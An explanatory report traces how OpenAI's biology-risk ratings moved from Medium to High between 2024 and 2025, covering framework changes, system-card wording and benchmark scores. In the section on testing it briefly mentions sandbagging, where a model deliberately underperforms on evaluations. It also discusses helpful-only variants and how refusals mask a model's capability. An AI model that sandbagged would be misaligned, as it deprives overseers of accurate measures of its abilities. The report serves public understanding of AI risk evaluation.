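# How OpenAI's biology risk rating rose from Medium to High, 2024 to 2025

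## What the Medium and High ratings meant

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests its most capable AI models for abilities that could help someone kill or injure people on a very large scale, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. The Preparedness Framework, the company's written rules for this, lists the abilities OpenAI tracks, defines how strong each must be to count as a serious danger, and commits the company to safeguards before it releases a model that strong.

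In September 2024 OpenAI was rating its newest models Medium for biological risk. By August 2025 it was treating two products as High: GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The two ratings come from different scales, because OpenAI replaced its scale in April 2025 with one that has no Medium level.

### The four levels of December 2023

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The framework grouped biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones (CBRN), and OpenAI planned to give the whole group a single rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical.

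A Low model is about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to people who are already experts, and so makes them better able to create a known threat. The examples OpenAI attached to this level are mostly about know-how and planning. The company thought the danger at Medium was limited, since experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". (Presumably the point about reputation is that such people have a lot to lose.)

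OpenAI defined a model as High if it met either of two criteria. The first was that it "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector", meaning a new means of attack. The second was that it helped "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI called this second kind of help "a major increase in accessibility, which requires drastic action". A model was Critical if it enabled an expert to make a highly dangerous new threat, enabled anyone to make a known one, or could complete the whole process through connected equipment without a person.

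Between Medium and High, the person getting the help changes from a specialist to someone with a little coursework. A mock scorecard in the beta, with an X in place of every number, shows how OpenAI meant to distinguish the two levels. One group would have a search engine and a GPT model, another would have only the search engine, and OpenAI would compare how well they did on a written task. It sketched this comparison once for biologists with doctorates and once for undergraduates. No amount of evidence for Medium is enough to show High, because a model can help the biologist a great deal and still leave the undergraduate stuck.

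OpenAI did not pretend that these lines were exact. It called its own thresholds "speculative" and expected to keep refining them.

The rating determined what OpenAI could do with a model. The company planned to run the same tests on each model without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation"), and to rate both versions. It could release a model only if the post-mitigation score was Medium or lower, and could develop a model further only if that score was High or lower. A model rated High before mitigation could therefore still reach the public if safeguards lowered its score to Medium. One safeguard OpenAI considered was restricting access to trusted parties. A High score before mitigation also required the company to strengthen its security to prevent anyone from stealing the model and running it without the safeguards.

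### The two thresholds of April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. Here are the biology rules of both versions side by side.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical |
| Low | "comparable utility to existing resources", such as textbooks | No such level |
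| Medium | "meaningfully improved assistance" for experts creating a known threat | No such level |
| High | An expert can develop a new threat, or anyone with basic training can create a threat | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats |
| Critical | An expert can develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or anyone can create a known threat, or the model does the full work unaided | An expert can develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model does the full work unaided |
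| Release | Only at Medium or below, after safeguards | At High, only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

OpenAI moved radiological and nuclear weapons to a separate list of risks that it studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. It kept chemistry and biology together but uses its biology tests as the indicators for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

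OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" help is help beyond what that person could have got with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so a new model's help can still count as counterfactual even if last year's chatbot already gave the same help.

The definition doesn't say how many novices a model must enable to be rated High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the beta's "anyone with basic training". Because of this gap, two careful people could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether a model is High.

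High also became narrower in one respect. Under the beta, a model that helped an expert create a new but weak threat was rated High, because OpenAI reasoned that a weak new threat would be an early sign of catastrophic ones. In version 2, that model meets the definition of neither High nor Critical, because High covers novices and known threats, while Critical requires the new threat to be highly dangerous. The change follows from a general rule OpenAI introduced at the same time, under which High means making existing dangers significantly worse and Critical means creating a new kind of danger.

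OpenAI confirms in its change log that it removed the "low" and "medium" levels, saying that "those levels were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". OpenAI could release a model rated Low or Medium without extra security, so the boundary between those two levels had no practical effect. Medium was the highest rating at which a model could be released, and the boundary between Medium and High, which did have consequences, remains as the High threshold.

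The scale therefore changed between the Medium and High ratings. Under the beta, Medium was a finding that a model helps experts. Since April 2025, a model that falls short of High has had no named level. The part of High about people with basic training carried over largely unchanged, so it is still reasonable to compare a February 2025 warning about High with an August 2025 rating.

The release rule changed more than the definition did. OpenAI stopped scoring the model a second time with safeguards in place, an approach it called "flawed". A model that refuses the test questions gets a low score, which doesn't show whether a determined user could get past the refusals. Under version 2, a High model stays High regardless of its safeguards. OpenAI first assesses whether the model has reached High, and if so, whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. The safeguards can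 be refusals that hold up under pressure, monitoring that catches misuse in time, or limits on who gets access. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if it confirms this rigorously, says so publicly, and stays more protective than the rival. For Critical, the guideline is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

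A released model could not keep a High score after mitigation in 2024. From April 2025 a High model could go on sale.

### How a test result becomes a rating

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for a year at a time, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse a decision. Nearly all of this was already in the beta, so under both versions a rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product. OpenAI's promise of outside checks became weaker. In 2023 it wrote that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, at intervals the advisory group would set. In 2025 it promised to bring in outside evaluators if it judged that a release needed deeper testing, and "when available and feasible".

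The evidence starts with automated tests. For each one, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which the model may have reached High. Reaching that score only gives the advisory group a reason to look closer. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed the High threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean expert consultations, deliberate attempts to draw dangerous answers out of the model, or laboratory studies by outsiders. The group bases its "holistic judgment" on all the evidence and on how far it trusts the tests.

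A case from October 2026 shows how OpenAI accounts for refusals when it compares a model's scores with the High threshold. OpenAI had released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, the indicative threshold for High was 80%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The model scored 78.3% when OpenAI took its most frequent answer over 32 attempts, but it had refused 9.4% of the questions. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for ability that safety training may be hiding, and that score was 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model was above the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High rating.

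Refusals can badly distort a score. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, has the same weights as GPT-Rosalind-6 (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves), but OpenAI has set it to refuse more often. Infobae reported that it refused 29.2% of the same questions and scored 63.3%, which is fifteen points lower than GPT-Rosalind-6.

A helpful-only model is an internal version that OpenAI trains to answer even unsafe requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do in a test. The "pre-mitigation" models in earlier reports served the same purpose. In version 2, OpenAI calls for a variant with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", run at its most capable settings with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a capable attacker could extract.

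Even then the score may be too low. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. After a model is finished, people keep finding better prompts and supporting software that raise its measured ability. In a hypothetical scenario in the beta, OpenAI's testers find a much more effective prompting technique and forecast Critical cybersecurity risk within six months. A model may also underperform on purpose when tested, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as a subject for research.

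OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 says that some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. A model may answer hard biology questions correctly without being able to get a novice through the practical work. A score above the threshold may therefore overstate what a novice could do with the model, although a score below it may also understate the model's abilities.

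That leaves a wide range in which nobody can say for certain whether a model is High. Version 2's list of outcomes for the advisory group does not include treating a model as High while this is uncertain, although the list is not exhaustive. By May 2026 OpenAI had stated in writing that when it could not rule out that a model had reached a new threshold, it had treated the model as having reached it, "even in the absence of direct evidence".

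OpenAI publishes a model's safety test results and ratings in a report called a system card. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, for which the company had published such findings before version 2 of the framework. The system card for o3 and o4-mini was the first that OpenAI issued under version 2. For major releases, the company promises to disclose the scope of testing, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, but it reserves the right to summarise or redact.

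### Whether High has changed since

The definition of High for biology appears to have stayed the same from April 2025 to late 2026. The best evidence is again the document of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It has three tiers for CBRN risk. Tier 2 repeats version 2's definition of High almost word for word, and Tier 3 does the same for Critical. Tier 1 covers the range from "minimal advantage" over a search engine to "minor uplift" for experts, which is roughly what the beta split between Low and Medium. However, the document counts much smaller disasters, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while version 2 starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI (2026) wrote on the day of publication that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation"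 of its approach, so the document does not replace the older rules.

In August 2026, however, OpenAI said it was revising the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also reported the plan. The pressure to revise the framework came from cybersecurity rather than biology. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and still linked to the company's April 2025 announcement for the rules. When OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October, it rated the model High for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new version of the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

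OpenAI has changed who works on the ratings more than it has changed their wording. In the beta framework, it gave the testing to a dedicated Preparedness team. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* that by August 2026 OpenAI had disbanded that team and divided the work on biological and other extreme risks among other units. The Safety Advisory Group still exists, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with it. This is looser than version 2, under which the group reviews every release the framework covers, though the November post also covers models still in training.

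## What OpenAI said about each model, September 2024 to June 2025

Between September 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI rated the biology risk of at least five releases as Medium, but its statements about novices changed. In September it said that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, but in February it said that they were close to being able to help novices do so.

### The Low rating for GPT-4o

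GPT-4o is the general-purpose model that OpenAI compared later models with. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* of 8 August 2024 rates it Low for biological threats. OpenAI wrote that the model "does not advance biological threat creation capabilities sufficient to meet our medium risk threshold".

ConductAtlas, a website that monitors changes in companies' documents, publishes what it presents as an excerpt from the card, in which OpenAI rates GPT-4o "medium for CBRN" and says it gives meaningful uplift to people seeking weapons. The scores in the card contradict this. The mistake probably comes from GPT-4o's overall rating, which was Medium because of persuasion. Under the beta framework, a model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, and the Safety Advisory Group had recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion and Low for everything else, including CBRN. GPT-4o's political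 articles and chatbots had beaten professional human writing in three comparisons out of twelve.

### o1-preview and o1-mini: "do not enable non-experts"

The biology rating rose five weeks later, on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. These were the first of its o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* rates both Medium for biology.

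OpenAI had found that the two models could help experts "with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat", which met its Medium threshold. As in the framework, it considered the risk from experts limited, but it said the capability "may provide a leading indicator of future developments". OpenAI was already hinting that models might help experts before they helped everyone else.

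OpenAI then wrote that, for the time being, the models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

That sentence mattered because helping people with only basic training was one of the things that would have given the models a High rating. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on LessWrong, asks what evidence OpenAI had for it. OpenAI said it was still developing a hands-on laboratory test that would study the question directly, and it released o1-preview without waiting for the result. A High rating would have delayed the release, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the answer it gave.

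The objection is a good one. OpenAI justified the sentence with an argument about what making a weapon requires, not with a measurement. It may well have been right about o1-preview, but it claimed more than it had measured. The same argument would also clear every future model that only produces text, however good its advice became, because no such model can do hands-on lab work.

Press coverage mostly repeated the claim. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* gave OpenAI's explanation that the risk was "only" medium because non-experts could not use the models to create biological threats.

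OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gave the versions of o1-preview with safety training the same rating as the versions without it, "to err on the side of caution". The Medium rating therefore did not depend on the model refusing dangerous requests.

### o1 and o3-mini: the rating stays at Medium

OpenAI (2024) published the card for the full o1 model on 5 December 2024. The biology rating was again Medium, with the note "Score unchanged from o1-preview". Apart from the model names, the summary was also unchanged, including the "leading indicator" and the sentence about non-experts. But OpenAI widened the heading from biological threats to chemical and biological ones.

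The tests listed in the December card provide little support for the sentence about non-experts. OpenAI labelled three of them "wet lab capabilities", meaning practical work at a laboratory bench, but all three consist of written questions. Such questions can show that a model knows how to fix a failed experiment, but not whether a beginner could read the answer and carry it out.

OpenAI ran the tests on a near-final version of o1 and concluded that the results still applied to the released version, because the changes between the two were small. The American and British AI safety institutes also tested a version of o1 before release, but OpenAI did not include their evaluations in the system card.

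A Medium rating did have some practical effect. OpenAI reported that it had stepped up its monitoring for CBRN misuse because of the rating.

On 31 January 2025 OpenAI (2025) published the card for o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model. OpenAI rated it Medium for CBRN, as the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, and the group again gave the same rating with and without safety training. In the card's introduction, OpenAI instead highlighted that o3-mini was its first model to reach Medium for autonomy, which covers skills such as doing AI research unaided.

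### Deep research went on sale before its card appeared

Two days later OpenAI released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web by itself, reads what it finds and writes a long report. It ran on an early version of o3, the full-size reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released.

The system card for deep research contains OpenAI's first warning that High was near, so the order of events matters. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), published on 2 February, OpenAI announced that the tool was available that day to subscribers to Pro, its most expensive individual plan at $200 a month, and that Plus and Team users would be next. Pro customers could at first make up to 100 queries a month, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Expands Access to Deep Research* (2025). On 25 February OpenAI extended deep research to its Plus, Team, Edu and Enterprise customers, with ten queries a month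 each, and raised the Pro limit to 120.

The system card is also from 25 February. Willison (2025), a programmer who keeps a daily blog, linked to it that day and noted that Plus subscribers were getting the tool at the same time. Pro subscribers had already been using the tool for 23 days when the card's warning was published.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the company carried out "rigorous safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews" before the Pro launch. Before the wider release, OpenAI did more human probing and automated testing for "select risks". The introduction doesn't make clear which round produced the biology warning. If it was the first, OpenAI already knew on 2 February what it told the public on 25 February; otherwise, it learned how close the model was to High only after paying subscribers had access. The first seems more likely, since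 OpenAI describes a final sweep of its tests before launch.

Neither possibility would have broken the release rule, since deep research was Medium.

### "On the cusp"

OpenAI rated deep research Medium in all four categories it tracked. Biology had been Medium since September 2024, and the only new result was in cybersecurity, where a model reached Medium for the first time. The new information about biology was on page 17 of the PDF, in the summary above the test results.

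The summary opens with the familiar finding that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI then wrote that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices real help with making known biological threats. Help of that kind would put a model over the High threshold. The company expected capabilities to keep rising quickly "and for models to cross this threshold in the near future".

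This summary does not include the September wording about non-experts and laboratory skills, the remark that the risk is limited because experts already have expertise, or the phrase "leading indicator".

The old claim and the new one could both be true. A model could *help* a novice a good deal, perhaps by saving months of mistakes, without *enabling* that novice to create a threat. But OpenAI had used the claim about enabling to explain why its models were no more dangerous than Medium, and it no longer offered that explanation. It didn't say in the summary whether it had changed its mind about how much hands-on skill matters, or whether it now thought good advice could make up for some of the missing skill.

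OpenAI didn't name the tests that had persuaded it or give a date for "the near future". It applied the warning to "our models", not just deep research. OpenAI said it was responding by investing more in safeguards and building harder tests that would be closer to real-world risks.

OpenAI also asked others to prepare for a time when a lack of information would do far less to stop people from making biological threats, and suggested better physical security for materials that could contribute to them. This advice fits the change in its view of novices, because keeping people away from dangerous materials becomes more important if a model can supply much of the knowledge that novices lack.

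### GPT-4.5: another Medium two days later

On 27 February OpenAI (2025) released a preview of GPT-4.5, which it called its largest and most knowledgeable model yet. OpenAI "did not find any significant increase in safety risk compared to existing models". The scorecard in its *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model Medium for CBRN risk.

This is consistent with the warning of two days earlier, because the "existing models" now included deep research, which OpenAI had just described as being on the cusp of High. A model could match deep research and still show no increase in risk. OpenAI had also designed GPT-4.5 to be more general-purpose than its reasoning models, which were strong in science.

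By the time of GPT-4.5, a Medium rating gave little information about a model's risk. OpenAI had used it in September for models that it said could not enable non-experts, and used it in February for GPT-4.5, which it thought was close to helping them.

### o3 and o4-mini: the same warning, with the rating "below High"

OpenAI (2025) published the card for o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, one day after version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, the three categories OpenAI now tracked. The biology summary still includes the finding that the models could help experts plan, but OpenAI removed the statement about meeting a Medium threshold when it dropped that level.

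OpenAI then repeated its February warning almost word for word, from "on the cusp" to the advice about physical security, introducing it with "As we wrote in our deep research system card".

OpenAI may have repeated its February conclusion because the tests of o3 had led it there again, or it may only have been reminding readers. Either way, the repetition is not independent confirmation, because deep research ran on an early version of o3, so OpenAI was largely assessing the same model twice. The April card does show that the company still held this view after seven weeks and a change of framework, though it still gave no date for "the near future".

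The text departs from the February card in one place, where OpenAI brought back the remark that the risk from experts is limited, along with the phrase "leading indicator". It did not bring back the sentence about non-experts and laboratory skills, which came directly after these words in the o1 cards. This suggests that OpenAI left that sentence out in February on purpose, not just to shorten the summary.

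OpenAI described help for experts as a possible sign of future developments but, somewhat oddly, wrote in the next paragraph that those developments were about to arrive.

Because OpenAI found that o3 was below High, its new rules did not require a Safeguards Report, which describes the protections around a model. OpenAI wrote that it had nonetheless "deployed significant mitigations" in the areas of risk it tracked. In April, then, the company was willing to say that a model was close to the High threshold, but it did not yet treat closeness as a reason to apply the rating early.

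### The post of 18 June 2025

OpenAI had put both of these warnings in long technical documents about particular models. Its next warning, on 18 June 2025, was a public post about biology alone, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. The company wrote, "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology", and confirmed that o3 was still below the High threshold.

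This was firmer than the April wording, which described current models as "on the cusp" and put the crossing at some unspecified point in the near future. OpenAI now expected upcoming models to cross the threshold, which ties the crossing to product releases, though the post names no model or month.

OpenAI also described the remaining obstacles differently. In September it had relied on non-experts' lack of hands-on skills. In June it wrote that "physical access to labs and sensitive materials remains a barrier" and added that such barriers were not absolute. It no longer presented a lack of skill as what keeps novices out. It also believed that "wet lab troubleshooting guidance can be risky in the wrong hands", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model cannot make up for missing laboratory skill. OpenAI did not explain the change in the post.

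OpenAI had still not published a laboratory result that would settle the matter. It said it was investing in "wet lab uplift studies", in which novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks. Nine months earlier, when it released o1-preview, it had been developing a hands-on test. In the post, OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that they "can't definitively predict real-world misuse".

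OpenAI chose to prepare anyway, because it did not think it acceptable "to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection was enough. Most of the post is therefore about safeguards. For questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, OpenAI planned to give the general public high-level explanations and withhold the detail a novice would need. Monitoring systems would block suspicious answers and pass some cases to human reviewers. OpenAI had also hired people to attack these defences, and it paired biologists with specialists in breaking models because few people could do both jobs.

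Although o3 was below High, it was already running with early versions of these measures, which OpenAI would need for a model at High. OpenAI wrote that it had used the experience to improve its systems and "work out the kinks" in human review. In a footnote, it added that following its release rule for High models could mean delaying a release or switching off features.

### What Johannes Heidecke told Axios

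In an interview on the same day, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). OpenAI's earlier warnings had not identified which models it meant. Heidecke's wording left open whether the very next model would reach High, and OpenAI gave Axios no exact timeframe.

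He also said OpenAI was more concerned about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with" than about completely new biological threats, which it was not yet worried about. The first concern matches the definition of High.

Heidecke told Axios that neither 99% performance nor a failure rate of one in 100,000 would be enough for the safeguards, and that "we basically need, like, near perfection". Human reviewers would have to quickly catch whatever the automated systems missed. This was a goal, and he gave no figure for how close OpenAI's systems were to it.

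Anthropic, a rival developer, had reached this point before OpenAI. Axios noted that Anthropic had activated new precautions a month earlier, when it released Claude 4, because the model might help with biological and nuclear threats.

Some coverage made the warning sound worse than it was. In Fortune, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025) referred to people with "little to no scientific expertise", and a summary above the article described OpenAI's models as reaching its "highest risk tier", although High is the second-highest. Axios also described these people as lacking a background in biology. OpenAI's own footnote refers to "novice actors with basic relevant training". The difference between no training and basic training is substantial because it had separated High from Critical in the beta framework.

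OpenAI's June statements were also predictions that models would *reach* High, which is a claim about what a model can do. The company later described a choice about how to handle a model, writing in the *GPT-5 System Card* that it had "decided to treat" the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, as it had done with ChatGPT agent.

The table gives the public statements up to 18 June 2025 in order.

| Date | Model or statement | Biology rating | Key wording |
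|---|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low | Not "sufficient to meet our medium risk threshold" |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | Medium | "do not enable non-experts"; "leading indicator" |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Medium | Same wording; "Score unchanged from o1-preview" |
| 31 January 2025 | o3-mini | Medium | Same rating with and without safety training, "to err on the side of caution" |
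| 25 February 2025 | Deep research (available to Pro users from 2 February) | Medium | "on the cusp"; "in the near future" |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Medium | No "significant increase in safety risk" |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Below High | "on the cusp" and "in the near future" repeated; "leading indicator" restored |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI's post on biology | o3 still below High | "upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels" |
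| 18 June 2025 | Heidecke's interview with Axios | No new rating | "some of the successors of our o3" |

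## How the models scored on OpenAI's biology question tests

OpenAI did not name the tests behind its "on the cusp" warning of February 2025, but most of the biology tests in its system cards are sets of written questions. OpenAI asks a model the questions, grades the answers and compares the score with an expert baseline, which is human specialists' score on the same test.

A baseline can be the score of the middle-ranked expert (the median), the score that only the top fifth of experts beat (the 80th percentile), or the score of several experts' combined answers (the consensus). The consensus is usually the hardest to beat, because combining answers tends to cancel out individual mistakes. All GPT-5 scores below are for its reasoning version.

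### Long-form biorisk questions

The long-form questions relate most directly to weapons. They cover sensitive information from five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and the model writes long answers in its own words. OpenAI wrote the questions and a detailed marking scheme with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. A version of o1-preview without safety training marks the answers. OpenAI checked its marks against a biosecurity expert's judgement and adjusted the scheme in response to the expert's feedback.

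In December 2024 OpenAI found that the o1 models did well at the four practical stages, often far better than GPT-4o, but that every model did poorly at the first stage, coming up with an idea. In February 2025 a version of deep research without safety training scored above 20% at all five stages. Helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini did the same in April. ChatGPT agent also did so in July, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

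The versions that OpenAI released refused to answer, so deep research with its safety training scored 0% at all the practical stages.

In February OpenAI wrote that this test was close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. The figure it reported was only 20%, so OpenAI probably meant that new models could now give partly correct answers at every stage, leaving no stage that only the best models could handle. In August OpenAI wrote just one sentence about GPT-5's results, reporting that the helpful-only version "seems to be able to synthesize biorisk-related information" at all five steps. It had written almost the same about o3.

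OpenAI doesn't compare these scores with an expert baseline in its commentary, so they can show that the models improved, but not whether or when they matched experts.

### Virology troubleshooting

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also ran its own tests on some of the models, supplied 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. The test is multimodal, so a model has to work with images as well as text. In the original format, the model picked one answer from a list.

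The full o1 model scored 59% in December 2024. OpenAI called this "a meaningful uplift" of 18 points over GPT-4o, which implies that GPT-4o scored about 41%. In April 2025, OpenAI gave the average human score as 40% and said that even GPT-4o scored higher.

OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low. If a model rated Low already beats the human average, beating that average can't be a sign that a later model has reached High.

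Scores rose very little after o1. Deep research with browsing scored 62% without safety training, OpenAI's best result up to then, and 55% with it. With safety training, o1 had scored 59%, four points more than deep research, even though deep research was the model that came with the warning about novices. In July, OpenAI found that a helpful-only ChatGPT agent with browsing did no better on this test than earlier models.

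The August scores aren't comparable with earlier ones such as o1's 59%, so a lower score doesn't mean that models got worse. SecureBio had changed the test so that a question can have several correct answers and the model has to select them, which is harder. OpenAI switched to the new format for GPT-5 in August on SecureBio's advice. The human baseline also changed, from an average of 40% to a median of 22.1% among experts in the field. Every model in the August comparison beat the new baseline.

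### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people in a field have but rarely write down. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific built a multiple-choice test of it, covering the same five stages as the long-form questions. They intended some questions to require knowing people in the field or tracking down a paper's authors, and others to require having tried the procedure. They never published the test, so a model could not have found the answers online.

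Models scored higher on the test than this description suggests. According to the LessWrong critic who questioned OpenAI's statement about non-experts, OpenAI's September 2024 chart showed GPT-4o at 66.7% and an almost finished o1-preview at 69.1%. OpenAI had not published a human score then. In December it published two, an expert median of 57% and a consensus score of 80%. In February it replaced the median with the 80th-percentile score for experts with doctorates, which was 63%.

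If the test stayed the same between September and February, GPT-4o already scored above the 63% baseline while OpenAI rated it Low. This baseline has the same problem as the virology baseline.

Deep research scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it, slightly ahead of every earlier model. Browsing raised o3's score by seven points but didn't improve o4-mini's. The models can't have gained these points by finding the answer key, because the answers aren't online. The gains suggest that some of the supposedly unwritten knowledge is written down, at least in pieces, and that a model with a search tool can put it together.

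In August 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 was "still the highest performing model" on the test, ahead of GPT-5, which was four months newer. No model had reached the consensus score of 80%.

### ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench

A protocol is the set of written instructions for an experiment. FutureHouse, a research organisation, created a multiple-choice test called ProtocolQA, and OpenAI made 108 of its questions open-ended. Each question presents a common published protocol with a serious error and describes the result in the laboratory. The model has to explain how to fix the protocol.

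OpenAI gave the open-ended version to 19 scientists who had doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42% and their consensus was 54%. (The o1 card gives the consensus as 57%, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It has no practical effect, since no model reached either figure.)

The test was much harder without answer options, evidently because recognising the right fix in a list is a lot easier than thinking of it. The final version of o1-preview had scored 81% on FutureHouse's multiple-choice format, but it scored below the scientists' 42% on the open-ended questions.

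Both o1 and o1-preview scored eight points higher than GPT-4o on the open-ended version. In February 2025, deep research set a new high of 28%, two-thirds of the median scientist's score.

BioLP-Bench is a similar published test with 800 short-answer questions drawn from 11 protocols. Experts score 38.4% on average. In December 2024, o1-preview scored 36% and the two versions of o1 scored 33% to 34%. OpenAI's figures imply that GPT-4o scored about 20%. Two months later, OpenAI reported that o3-mini and every later model it had tested scored above the expert average.

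That was a real change, and it happened while OpenAI's language about novices was shifting, but it matters less than it seems to. BioLP-Bench's creator has said that the human participants were graduate students because money was short, so calling them "experts" is generous. OpenAI also considered the test contaminated, meaning a model might score higher because it had seen or looked up the answers. It thought ProtocolQA was more diverse and better verified, and the same models still scored far below the scientists on that test.

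The two tests are supposed to measure nearly the same skill, but they can give different results for the same models. BioLP-Bench's creator gave the example of GPT-4o and an older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, 53% to 48%, but more than twice as high on BioLP-Bench, 17% to 7.1%. Nobody seems to know why. In OpenAI's own results, o3-mini similarly beat the expert score on BioLP-Bench but fell below the 63% line on tacit knowledge.

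OpenAI left BioLP-Bench out of its list of biology tests for o3 in April. It also dropped WMDP Biology, a published multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which o1 had scored 86% and deep research 90%. Scores that high made it hard to use the test to distinguish a dangerous model from its predecessor.

### How o3's 43% disappeared

In April 2025, the helpful-only version of o3 with browsing became the first model to pass the scientists' median score on ProtocolQA, with 43% against 42%. The test has 108 questions, so the difference was about one question.

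OpenAI warned in the same card that some risk of contamination remained. FutureHouse had published the original questions, so people could discuss them online, and a model with a browser might find hints in those discussions even if it found no answers. Those hints would raise the model's score above what it could achieve on its own.

OpenAI had checked for this effect in February and found little sign of it. Deep research scored 28% with browsing and 27% without. But a later model might search better than deep research or look in different places.

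In July, three months after reporting the 43%, OpenAI plotted a lower score for the same version of o3, which it attributed to "further decontamination efforts". Every model was now below 42% again. ChatGPT agent had the highest score, and still did when OpenAI tested GPT-5 in August.

By then OpenAI was blocking a list of websites during the test. It also ran an automated classifier over the model's browsing to flag possible cheating, and staff reviewed every flagged case. These measures are sensible, but they miss any cheating that uses only unlisted sites and isn't flagged by the classifier.

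Corrections like this can be large. In February, OpenAI made one for its hacking challenges, where a model with a browser could find other people's solutions. After OpenAI removed the attempts that had used hints or solutions from the web, deep research's success rate on university-level challenges fell from 56.8% to 39%. With those attempts removed, OpenAI found that browsing gave the model no clear advantage.

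OpenAI rated o3 below High while its own chart showed the model scoring above the median expert in biology. In July, with o3's score corrected and no model above that baseline any more, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, so its reason wasn't that a model had passed the baseline.

### TroubleshootingBench

In August 2025 OpenAI added TroubleshootingBench, a test that avoids some of these problems. Scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols they had personally used in the laboratory. If they had adapted one from a publication, they had to change at least several steps significantly. They wrote three questions for each protocol, each with a realistic mistake and the failed result it led to, and other experts reviewed the questions. The test has 156 questions on 52 protocols.

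The procedures in TroubleshootingBench are not available online, so a model can't look them up. The test shares this use of unpublished material with the tacit knowledge test, and like ProtocolQA, it requires the model to write a short answer instead of choosing one.

Twelve other experts with doctorates took the test. OpenAI used their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. The 80th percentile of twelve scores depends on two or three of them, so a different twelve experts could easily have produced a different threshold.

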